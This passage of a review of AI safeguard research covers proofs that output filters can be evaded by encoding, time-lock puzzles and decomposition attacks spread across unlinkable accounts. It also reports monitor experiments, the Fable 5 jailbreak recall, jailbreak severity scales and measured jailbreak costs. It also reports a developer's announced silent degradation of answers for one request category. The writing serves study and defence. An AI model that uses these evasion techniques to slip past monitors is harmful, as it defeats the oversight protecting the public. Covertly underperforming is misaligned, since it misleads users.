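A practical filter would block the program, which would inconvenience almost no one. The theorem rules out a filter that never errs in either direction, but a filter may still err very rarely. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite text, an error-free filter exists only when some algorithm can decide which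 texts the policy forbids. Otherwise every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. They stress that this sets no minimum for the average error rate, since those texts may hardly ever occur. If answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because it could check each answer against a complete list of forbidden ones. However, for answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, making that list would require classifying 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts.

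Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument that does apply to answers of limited length. Suppose the user and the model share a code that the filter lacks. An encoded answer is as harmful as the original to someone who can decode it, and any innocent-looking text might be a harmful one in code. A filter that must catch every harmful answer would have to block everything. The argument holds only if the model can apply any code the user describes and the mere possibility of a hidden meaning counts as a violation. It also covers only filters that read the answer alone. The user normally has to explain the code in the prompt, where an exchange classifier can read it.

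Their third argument is about split tasks, which they call mosaic prompts. A forbidden text *w* consists of permissible pieces *e*₁ to *e*ₙ arranged in a structure *S*:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

The filter can check each piece of a split task, but the attacker requests the pieces in separate conversations and doesn't reveal how they fit together. Even if a filter permitted only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", an attacker could still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time.

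This proves that checking answers one by one can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't make every forbidden text easy to obtain, because the attacker has to know the text's structure already. For example, every filter permits the letters of the alphabet, but they don't help someone who doesn't know what to spell. How much a real attacker gains depends on how much of the difficulty lies in obtaining the pieces rather than putting them together. Glukhov and colleagues say this has to be assessed case by case.

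### Measuring what harmless answers leak

In a later paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the leak by how much closer the answers bring an attacker to a forbidden conclusion. If *p* is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer, the leakage is

leakage = *p*(after) × log [*p*(after) / *p*(before)]

An attacker whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 25% to 75% gains 0.75 × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% multiplies the probability by nine but gains only 0.02, because the correct answer still looks very unlikely to the attacker.

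A service could try to cap the total leakage across answers. If each answer leaks at most ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for any dependence between them. To keep each answer within ε, Glukhov and colleagues propose returning the model's real answer only some of the time and an empty one otherwise. Suppose the worst possible answer leaks 0.8, and the service wants ten independent answers to leak no more than 0.4 in total. Each may then leak 0.04, so the service can return a real answer only 5% of the time (0.04/0.8). An honest user would have to ask about twenty times to get one.

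The guarantee covers a stated number of requests, so it offers little protection if an attacker can open any number of accounts. Calculating the worst case also requires knowing what attackers already believe, and no service knows this. By the paper's more general theorem, any such guarantee limits what honest users can learn, but the limit is tight only where they want the same knowledge as the attacker. A safe service could still be useful for everything else.

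The accompanying experiment was small. On multiple-choice biology questions that Llama Guard 3 had flagged, average leakage was 0.95 when the question was split and 0.43 with the jailbreak method PAIR. With the same attacker model, the difference on chemistry questions could easily have been due to chance.

### Hiding a request from a faster filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, ask what a filter can detect if it has much less computing time than the model it guards. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One such puzzle is to compute

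*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret primes and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. A solver has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 33 = 3 × 11, the solver needs ten squarings. The maker can first reduce the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to its remainder modulo (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 4, and then compute 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle *n* is far too large to factor, and *t* can be in the billions.

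A language model uses random numbers to choose its words. In the proof, the attacker uses a model to generate an innocent-looking prompt, but replaces the random numbers with a time-lock puzzle that hides a harmful instruction. The target model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, the filter also cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

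The theorem is that such a model exists, and the researchers construct one to prove it. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), concedes that this model may behave in a contrived way. Ball and colleagues argue that an outside regulator's filter would have to work on every model, so a single counterexample is enough. That is fair for a regulator who can't inspect the model, but the result is less worrying for a developer who filters its own model and has no reason to think it unlocks hidden puzzles.

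The theorem also doesn't cover filters with as much computing time as the model, or probes that read the model's activations. A second theorem extends the result to output filters, including ones more powerful than the model, but it assumes harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure. It therefore doesn't apply when the danger is plain from the text, as in a working recipe.

The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates what these proofs establish. In a small experiment, encoding jailbreak prompts raised the share that got past Llama Guard 2 from 34% to between 66% and 88%. This confirms that a lightweight filter can miss content it doesn't decode. But the attack was a single disguised prompt, not a decomposition attack, so a stronger filter could in principle catch it.

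### Who pools the answers?

*LLM Censorship* left open whether a monitor with a complete memory could do better. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026) addresses that question with two definitions. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect, for instance because they came from one account. An *access coalition* is the set of requests whose answers reach one party, who can combine them. The two can differ, as when an attacker spreads the requests of one coalition over three accounts, which form three linkable groups. A single group can also contain several coalitions if colleagues share an account but not their work.

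Suppose that a harmful task needs three parts, A, B and C, and that three new accounts each request one of them. In one world, a single attacker owns all three accounts. In the other, they belong to strangers who will never meet. The wording, order, timing and account data are identical in both worlds, so any monitor must treat them identically:

| The monitor's decision | One attacker owns the accounts | Three strangers own them |
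|---|---|---|
| Allow A, B and C | The attacker completes the task | No harm results |
| Allow A and B, block C | The attack fails | One innocent user gets a refusal |

A more capable monitor would not help, because the two worlds differ only after the answers have left the service. Anything the service computes from the requests, including draft answers, activations and the scores of other classifiers, is the same in both.

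This argument alone doesn't establish how often a monitor will be wrong, because the two worlds may not be equally likely. If the three requests arrived within a minute of each other from accounts opened the same morning, a monitor could reasonably guess that they came from the attacker. To derive an error rate, the researchers assume the worst case for the defender, which they call role exchangeability. Under this assumption, the attacker's request for each part looks the same as the honest requests for it, even given the whole history. The defender otherwise has every advantage, including a complete history, unlimited computing power and, optionally, perfect knowledge of which part each request supplies.

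### The bound for one attempt

Under that assumption, and if the attacker tries each part only once, the lowest success rate that any monitor can achieve is

success rate = 1 − *B*/*D*

or zero if *B* is larger than *D*. Here *B* is the number of honest requests for these parts that the service will accept blocking, on average. *D* is the number of honest requests for whichever part the fewest honest people want. If the service protects several tasks that have no parts in common, *D* is the sum over all of them.

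If a task has four parts and honest users request each part 100 times, a service that may block at most 1% of these 400 requests can block four. Blocking any one part stops the attack, so the monitor's best strategy is to use all four blocks on a single part. But it can't tell the attacker's request for that part from the 100 honest ones, so it must block them all with the same probability, which can be at most 4%. The attack therefore succeeds at least 1 − 4/100 = 96% of the time.

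The result depends on the least popular part. If honest users request three of the parts 100 times each but the fourth only four times, the 1% limit lets the monitor block about three of the 304 honest requests. If all of those are requests for the fourth part, the attacker's success rate falls to 24%. A task is therefore much easier to stop if hardly anyone else wants one of its parts. Splitting a task into more parts can also hurt the attacker. With ten equally popular parts, the monitor can stop 10% of attacks under the same 1% limit.

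The 1% is a share of the honest requests for the same parts, which may be a tiny fraction of all traffic. In one of the paper's simulations, those requests were 0.061% of all honest requests, so a monitor that blocked a quarter of them would block less than 0.02% of all honest requests. The 96% therefore applies to a service that limits refusals for the people doing that kind of work, not just for its users as a whole.

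### How honest users' accounts change the result

The bound assumes that the account sending a request doesn't help distinguish the attacker from the company. In practice, a company may request part A every day from the same account, while the attacker uses a new one. A monitor can then block each new account's first request for A. If the company sends 1,000 requests for A and the attacker sends one, the monitor blocks the attacker's request and only one of the company's.

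This works only if honest users return to the same accounts. If each honest job also comes from a new account, the rule blocks honest users as often as attackers. The researchers calculated that, for the same set of tasks, stopping every attack would mean blocking about 0.80% of the honest requests for the same parts if accounts were stable, which is within a 1% cap. If every job came from a new account, it would mean blocking 17.54%, and a service that kept to the 1% cap would let about 94% of attacks succeed.

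At the 1% cap, groupings sampled between these extremes had a median success rate of 80%, and nine in ten results lay between 36% and 91%. No public data show where a real service falls in this range, because published conversation datasets don't reliably link accounts or show who shares answers.

### Why retries help the attacker

A rule that blocks the first request from a new account fails as soon as the attacker sends a second one. A stricter rule would keep blocking, but it would also refuse an honest newcomer who tries again, so the service would use up its 1% allowance for refusing honest requests faster. At the favourable extreme, the attacker's best achievable success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

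Part of that rise comes from counting every refused request as a mistake. If the service instead counts honest jobs that never get an answer, sixteen refusals to the same person count as one mistake, and the bound stays the same regardless of the number of retries. This measure may be closer to what matters to users, though it ignores the added frustration of repeated refusals.

Retries have another advantage for the attacker that doesn't depend on the counting. Suppose the monitor lets each of four parts through with probability *r* on each independent try. After *R* tries per part, the attack succeeds with probability

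[1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*]⁴

If *r* is 50%, the attacker's chance of success is 6% after one try, 88% after five and 99.6% after ten. The monitor can stop the attacker permanently only by always blocking at least one part. If it can't distinguish the attacker's requests from those of honest users, it will block that part for them too.

This formula assumes that the monitor evaluates each attempt independently. A monitor that keeps a record of what it blocked, as TwinGate does, can block similar requests later. But where many honest users want the same things as the attacker, it also blocks their requests.

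The attacker also learns more from each decision than the defender does, because the attacker sees which wording or account got through, while the service doesn't learn whether it blocked a criminal or a student. In simulations, an attacker that used a standard learning algorithm and knew only whether each request had passed reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

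### Testing real monitors against the theory

To test monitors under these conditions, the researchers wrote 500 harmful programming tasks, used nine for development and put the other 491 through four checks:

1. Two commercial models refuse the whole task.
2. An open-weight model without refusals, which plays the attacker's own model, can't complete it alone.
3. That model splits the task into parts, and the protected service gives a working answer to each one when it arrives by itself.
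4. The combined answers pass a test of the complete task.

The second check ensures that the service makes the attacker at least somewhat more capable of misuse. In all, 262 tasks passed. The main experiments use the 91 tasks in which every part had at least ten matched harmless requests. These are requests that appear in an innocent context and whose answers pass the same test. The 91 tasks have 365 parts, about four each, and 11,393 matched requests. The researchers set aside 11 further families of tasks that they did not use to train or tune any monitor.

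A policy could block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary chatbot traffic. The table gives results on the unseen families in the hardest setting, which had over eleven matched requests for every attack request and a new account for each part. Several of the monitors are simplified versions of those tested elsewhere.

| Policy | Attacks that succeed, one attempt | Two attempts | Matched harmless requests blocked |
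|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a stateless filter | 99.4% | 100% | 0.30% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cross-account clustering | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of earlier requests | 37.9% | 52.1% | 16.3% |
| Judge with earlier requests and task descriptions | 94.0% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Ledger of neutral records | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
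| Matching requests to known parts | 72.9% | 91.6% | 5.5% |
| Perfect knowledge of parts, one ledger per account | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Every policy within both caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. The three policies that stopped more attacks exceeded the 1% cap. With only one matched request for each attack request, 40% of attacks succeeded against the running summary with one attempt, and 84% succeeded with five.

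Several monitors blocked nothing because their thresholds, chosen on other tasks, were too high for these. The researchers therefore searched afterwards for the best threshold for each monitor whose scores they had, which excluded TwinGate and the clustering monitor. With these thresholds, 96% of attacks still succeeded at the 1% cap and 60% at a 10% cap. Stopping every attack required blocking 65% of the matched requests.

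These figures are still weak evidence about the original monitors. Four of the adapted versions used a small, 2-billion-parameter judge model that read only the first 400 characters of a request. Nearly all the matched requests in the main test set opened with more than 400 characters of background, so the excerpt ended before the question. The adapted version of TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens. Correcting that and two related faults didn't give it a usable threshold, but the judges might have done better with longer excerpts.

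The policies with perfect knowledge of the parts avoid this problem and give clearer evidence. With one ledger for the whole service, such a policy stopped every attack but blocked 25% of the matched requests. With one ledger per account, it blocked no honest users but also no attackers. Of the three, only the reference policy, which also knew who would pool the answers, stopped every attack without blocking any honest request.

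The experiment can't show that real attackers are indistinguishable from honest users, because the researchers built that into the design by keeping the traffic fixed and varying which of the matched requests belonged to the attacker. A careless attacker who reuses the same phrases, or opens all the accounts in one evening, would be easier to catch. The tasks are synthetic programming exercises, and models wrote the harmless requests. Biology projects may have rarer parts, which the bound suggests would be easier to protect.

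### Defences outside the proof

The proof doesn't cover a service that gets information from outside the traffic or limits what people can do with the answers. The researchers name several such measures, each with drawbacks.

If reliable identity checks limited each person to one account, that account's ledger would show requests A, B and C together, and the service could refuse the last. This addresses the missing information more directly than any change to the monitor. It wouldn't stop accomplices who divide the requests among themselves, people who buy or steal verified accounts, or an attacker who gets part C from a competing service. Privacy-preserving credentials, which can prove that someone is entitled to an account without revealing a name, would reduce the personal data that identity checks require, but would still shut out people without the right documents.

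Charging for new accounts or imposing a waiting period makes opening accounts and retrying attacks more expensive or slower, though it doesn't reveal who is pooling the answers. In the hardest setting, an attack needed only three or four accounts on average, so a hypothetical deposit of $20 per account would add about $70 to its cost. That might deter someone who runs thousands of attacks, but it is unlikely to deter someone with one serious aim. A deposit high enough to deter that person would also keep out students and small firms. Rate limits burden honest users less, but a patient attacker can wait them out.

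The service could also require authorisation for sensitive work, so that only vetted users get certain answers. The bound can help decide which answers to restrict. An attack fails if the attacker can't get one necessary part, so the best part to restrict is one that few honest people need. If only four laboratories ask for a particular procedure, vetting them is easy. But if every part is as common as reading a file or sending an e-mail, authorisation would have to cover almost everyone. Vetting also takes time, tends to favour people at established institutions, and doesn't protect against an approved insider.

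Finally, the service can control how people use the answers. When it runs an agent itself, it can keep the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment), limit its tools and check each action before it happens. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can inspect every program in advance and block exactly the dangerous ones. But Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that observes every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can exactly enforce a ban on a named set of actions without predicting what the program will do. If the ban covers sending customer records outside the company, the monitor can block the transfer however many harmless-looking requests led up to it.

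That guarantee covers only the actions on the banned list, and a harmful result may come from a combination of permitted actions. It also ends once a user copies the answer and runs it elsewhere. To extend it, a service would have to stop handing over code and run everything itself, which many programmers would not accept. For written advice, the service can only release less information to everyone, including honest users, as with safe-completion training.

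## Deployed systems: a recall, its repair and recorded misuse

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for every user. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government had responded with export controls. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The case raised the questions of who decides how serious a jailbreak is and how many harmless requests a service should block to stop it. Trials and proofs mostly do not address these questions.

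### The recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to withhold abilities the model already had. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the safeguards. It acknowledged at launch that they were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests.

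Amazon researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, it barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

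### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argues that the technique added little to what weaker models could already do. It gave those models the same problems and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight models, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concludes that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the filter had been blocking as a precaution.

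Comparing with weaker models is the right test, but it shows only that the outputs in Amazon's report were not unique to Fable 5, not what the technique would have produced on harder targets. Anthropic makes the broader claim that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its post gives the outcome of its tests without saying how it ran them. Those details matter because a weak model may find a flaw easily if the tester has already narrowed down where to look.

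The exploit code is harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities, because the filter let through a kind of output it was supposed to stop. In July Anthropic published the categories of request that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block, and exploit development is among them. However, a defender may well need exploit code to prove that a flaw is real, and any of the weaker models could have written this code.

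The government has given much less technical detail. Insider.gr's *Amazon* (2026), a Greek news report, says that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) collects further accounts from American newspapers. In one, officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. In another, a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company was given a sudden 90-minute deadline and no prior warning of a national-security threat. Amodei reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow and not a universal jailbreak.

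Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique. If true, this would help explain the urgency, but no public evidence supports it. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took concerns to the administration, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

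Critics mostly objected to the remedy. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in the same Reuters report, called the order "not well thought-out" because it barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from research. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that companies need to know in advance what standard a model must meet. DeepLearning.AI discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, though the criticism is aimed at the government, not Anthropic.

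### What the repair changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and it blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. The company adds that in some of the remaining cases, the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

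The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that Fable 5 would not answer basic biology questions.

A request blocked on Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The repair therefore probably denied very little to an attacker using this technique. It may do more against variants that would otherwise give attackers abilities only Fable 5 has, but Anthropic gives no figures for those.

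Anthropic later reversed part of the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (2026), the successor model may find software vulnerabilities but still may not develop exploits for them. The company reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes this partly to the change. Some of the improvement therefore comes from allowing more requests rather than from distinguishing between them more accurately. The change also suggests that Anthropic had come to regard most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June as acceptable use.

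### The safety margin

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its filters block on purpose, wider than for any earlier model. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
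| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

An invented example shows how a margin weakens jailbreaks. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. A request for ransomware scores 90, and a request to check a company's own code for common flaws scores 40. A jailbreak lowers both scores by 30 points. If the filter blocks everything above 70, the ransomware request falls to 60 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 30, the ransomware request is still blocked, and the jailbreak lets through only the code check, which falls to 10.

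The lower threshold also makes the filter block the code check every day for people who have no jailbreak and no bad intentions. The margin does not help against an attack that makes the dangerous request look entirely ordinary, or against a well-made decomposition attack, whose parts already score low.

At launch, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help a weapons developer, and because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then revised the filter's written rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. On 7 August Anthropic announced that the update had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 should now usually answer questions about symptoms or laboratory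 results.

The filter still blocks dual-use research such as virology. Anthropic checked that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how many attacks the filter missed before and after the change. Without those figures, readers can't tell how much of the 85% comes from better discrimination and how much from a smaller margin.

### Falling back to a weaker model

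A wide margin is much easier to accept when blocked requests go to a less capable model, because someone with a harmless question usually still gets a usable answer. This design makes sense if the danger lies in what the stronger model adds. It also requires the developer to keep checking the weaker model, which receives the requests the filter blocks. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 in June, but by August the fallback for biology was Opus 5, a newer model.

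The notice of the switch is fair to honest users, who can rephrase the question or discount the answer, but an attacker also learns from it that the last attempt failed.

For one category, requests that might help to build competing AI models, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits. Willison (2026) quotes its announcement that the model would still respond but give less effective help, through changes to the prompt or to its internal processing that users would not see. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hidden limits give attackers less feedback. But a researcher caught by mistake might spend days on bad advice without knowing that it was deliberately poor, and could hardly report the error. Willison believed that Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions of this kind.

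### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute in June was hard to resolve partly because the two sides had no common measure of severity. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four components:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
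- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include the lack of a quick repair, or a jailbreak that has produced one especially dangerous result.

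Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own version 1.0 in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) notes that it closely resembles Anthropic's draft, though the outlet could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum scores each of the four components from zero to three and groups them under severity and likelihood. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. A three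 for scope requires the technique to work without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework before then. Kumari adds in *Explained* (2026) that the Forum will test version 1.0 on a range of jailbreaks. The framework covers only cybersecurity, and no equivalent exists yet for biology.

If Anthropic's account of June is right, the Amazon technique provided no capability gain and would have scored CJS-0. Yet the government treated it as grounds for export controls. With a shared scale, the two sides could have seen where they disagreed, but someone would still have had to decide which tools count as available and whether the jailbreak could do more than its finders had demonstrated.

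Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak of a better-guarded model becomes less severe on the scale when a rival company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, which gives attackers an alternative. This is a reasonable way to decide which faults to repair first, but a poor reason to leave a fault in place, since the rival model's safeguards may later improve or the model may become unavailable.

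Another weakness is that developers apply the scale to their own products. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Adam Gleave and others, describes developers as willing to listen to outside researchers but inclined to contest the severity of a finding. Developers also set the timetable for repairs alone and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so he knows the process well but also has an interest in how it changes. The article names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

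Governments may use other criteria. The White House has discussed a framework for assessing models' cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View* (2026). The framework calls for developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Secrecy may protect information about attacks, but it also prevents outside researchers from predicting whether a jailbreak that the Forum would rate as low would lead to another recall.

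### How long does a universal jailbreak take to find?

No developer claims its safeguards are unbreakable, so testers often measure how much work it takes to break them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. In Anthropic's bounty trials, the time needed rose from an average of 27 hours to 100 hours for the one attack that beat the first redesigned filter.

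These figures all suggest that safeguards are taking longer to break, but they can't form a single trend because the testers differed in skill and in how much they could see of the filter's decisions, and each team set its own standard for a universal jailbreak. Seven hours is still a short time for anyone planning a serious attack.

FAR.AI measured money instead. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives more detail on the campaign of stacked attacks that found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers started from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Against each model they ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had helped to design:

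| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok, about 6% of the random combinations worked as universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. A test that uses only random search could therefore make a model look far safer than it is.

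The $14,200 figure is a lower bound because the search ended without a success. It would pay for 142 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, only somewhat more than the 100 hours that one attacker spent on Anthropic's redesigned filter. FAR.AI presents its attacks as a basic set that any leading model should withstand, so passing does not show how well a model would resist a specialist who adapts to it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that tailored attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in up to about 5% of attempts.

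Persistence seems to matter with newer models too. A tracker launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026). The article gives no figures for this finding.

### Misuse on record

In two public cases, people divided a harmful project into separate requests. In one, the man responsible for a vehicle explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT a series of questions beforehand. Police learned this from their own investigation and disclosed it after the attack, which any monitoring in place had not prevented. OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet and warnings against harmful use.

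In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign whose operators had used Claude to break into organisations' computer systems, dividing the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. The company had noticed suspicious activity in September, traced the campaign over about ten days, and banned the accounts as it identified them. Account-level monitoring therefore detected a pattern that checks on single requests had missed, but only after the operators had broken into a small number of their targets.

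Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for business customers that don't let a service keep the records this kind of detection needs. The system will store the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

Two cases can't show how common such misuse is. Anthropic reported on its own service and chose what to publish, and the Las Vegas case became known only because it ended in an explosion that the police investigated. An attacker whom nobody noticed would appear in neither kind of record. A developer that publishes more cases may have more misuse or may search for it more thoroughly.

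The cases also have no comparison group to show what the same people would have done without the model. If the Las Vegas answers were available through an ordinary search, the model may have added little. The espionage operators probably saved a great deal of labour, but how much further Claude helped them get is a matter of judgement. This kind of evidence can also be uncertain. A China-linked group was suspected of exploiting Fable 5, but neither side has published anything that would settle the question.

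### Do ordinary users attack like automated systems?

Logs of ordinary conversations avoid one of these problems, because nobody selected them for a dramatic outcome. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) uses 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. These include general chatbot traffic, conversations that users chose to share, and two sets from red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference. The paper examines whether jailbreaks are more complex than normal conversations, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text is to a language model.

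They found almost no difference. To compare two groups, they used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(*a* > *b*) − P(*a* < *b*)

Here *a* is the value for a random text from one group and *b* the value for a random text from the other. A δ of 0 means that neither group tends to have higher values. δ exceeded 0.15 in either direction in only 3 of 36 comparisons. The largest δ, 0.20, was for length and means that, ignoring ties, a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation in about 60% of random pairs.

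Creo and colleagues conclude that human jailbreaking has a practical limit, and they reject the idea of an endless arms race. In the largest dataset with usable dates, the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, while the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. They attribute the drop in toxicity to model updates.

The result depends heavily on how Creo and colleagues defined a jailbreak. A classifier gave each message a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user did. They chose this definition because intent is hard to measure in such data. But under it, an exchange of obscenities would count as a successful jailbreak, and a polite request for malware that received a polite and complete answer would count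 as normal. The framing attacks that worked best in AI4I's campaign read like messages from a compliance team, so most would probably count as normal too, as would nearly every part of a decomposition attack.

The argument for a ceiling is also weaker than it sounds, because it relies partly on the finding that none of the measures follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are relatively common. A measure can have no maximum even if its extreme values are rarer than a power law predicts.

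The study makes it plausible that most people who provoke toxic replies write much like everyone else. It provides little evidence about attackers who use software, whose main advantage is the ability to send thousands of variants and learn from each refusal. Measures of single messages don't capture that persistence, and an automated attack can consist entirely of plain, readable prompts.

Creo and colleagues call the balance fragile because ordinary users might copy more sophisticated attacks once researchers publish them. FAR.AI's results against Grok and Gemini suggest this concern is justified, since its testers needed only public techniques, software to combine them and, for the most effective attacks, some expert guidance.
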